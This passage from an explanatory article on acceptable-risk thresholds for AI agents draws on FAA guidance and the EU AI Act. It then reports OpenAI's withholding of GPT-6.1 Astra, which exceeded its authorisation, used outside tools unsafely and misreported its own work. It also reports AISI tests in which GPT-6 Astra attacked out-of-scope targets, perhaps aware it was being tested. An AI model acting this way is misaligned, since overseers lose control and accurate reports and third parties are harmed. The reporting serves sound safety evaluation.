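The same guidance also gives reason to be wary of the approver's 90%. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, designers must check that the crew will recognise the warning, have time to respond and not be overloaded. If so, the analysis can assume that the crew responds correctly. If not, the designers must change the system. The support agent's company can partly measure the approver's error rate by testing her with planted requests, but those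 tests measure her performance on ordinary mistakes, and she would still approve every deletion that followed the wrong policy.

Asking the account's owner to confirm would probably stop most of the errors on a day when the system applies the wrong rule, because she doesn't rely on the company's policy. But customers who ignore the confirmation email may also fail to notice a missing account within 30 days. Never treating silence as consent would protect them.

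### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to identify the risks and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system overall, must then be "judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

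The Act requires developers to test against measures and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't define an acceptable level of error. Developers therefore largely choose the threshold themselves. Having a threshold is better than having none, because an inspector can ask for the reasoning behind it and compare it with the results. But two developers of similar systems could set thresholds ten times apart.

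These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, an agent that only closes customer accounts would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so its operator would have to consult other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights.

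### OpenAI's bar for GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of what it did as an agent. The model was finished, and the company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

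In tests described in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported what it had and hadn't done, which would make its errors harder to find and undo.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to find the right balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that treats a login page as an obstacle to get past will finish more tasks but also break into more systems, so a test that scored only finished tasks would have rated GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

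None of these reports gives a numerical threshold, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or how often a future model may exceed its authority and still pass. The standard may be partly relative, since Rai reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. French railway engineers have long used a similar rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. This rule prevents safety from declining, but it doesn't show that the earlier system was safe enough.

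Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, through simulated cyber-security exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. In some runs GPT-6 Astra attacked even after being told that any target not on the list was out of bounds. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

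OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with safeguards and withheld its successor. The 29.2% can't be compared directly with what users would experience, because of those safeguards. But OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can say whether a rate of 6.3% would have been low enough, or what rate with the safeguards on would have been too high.
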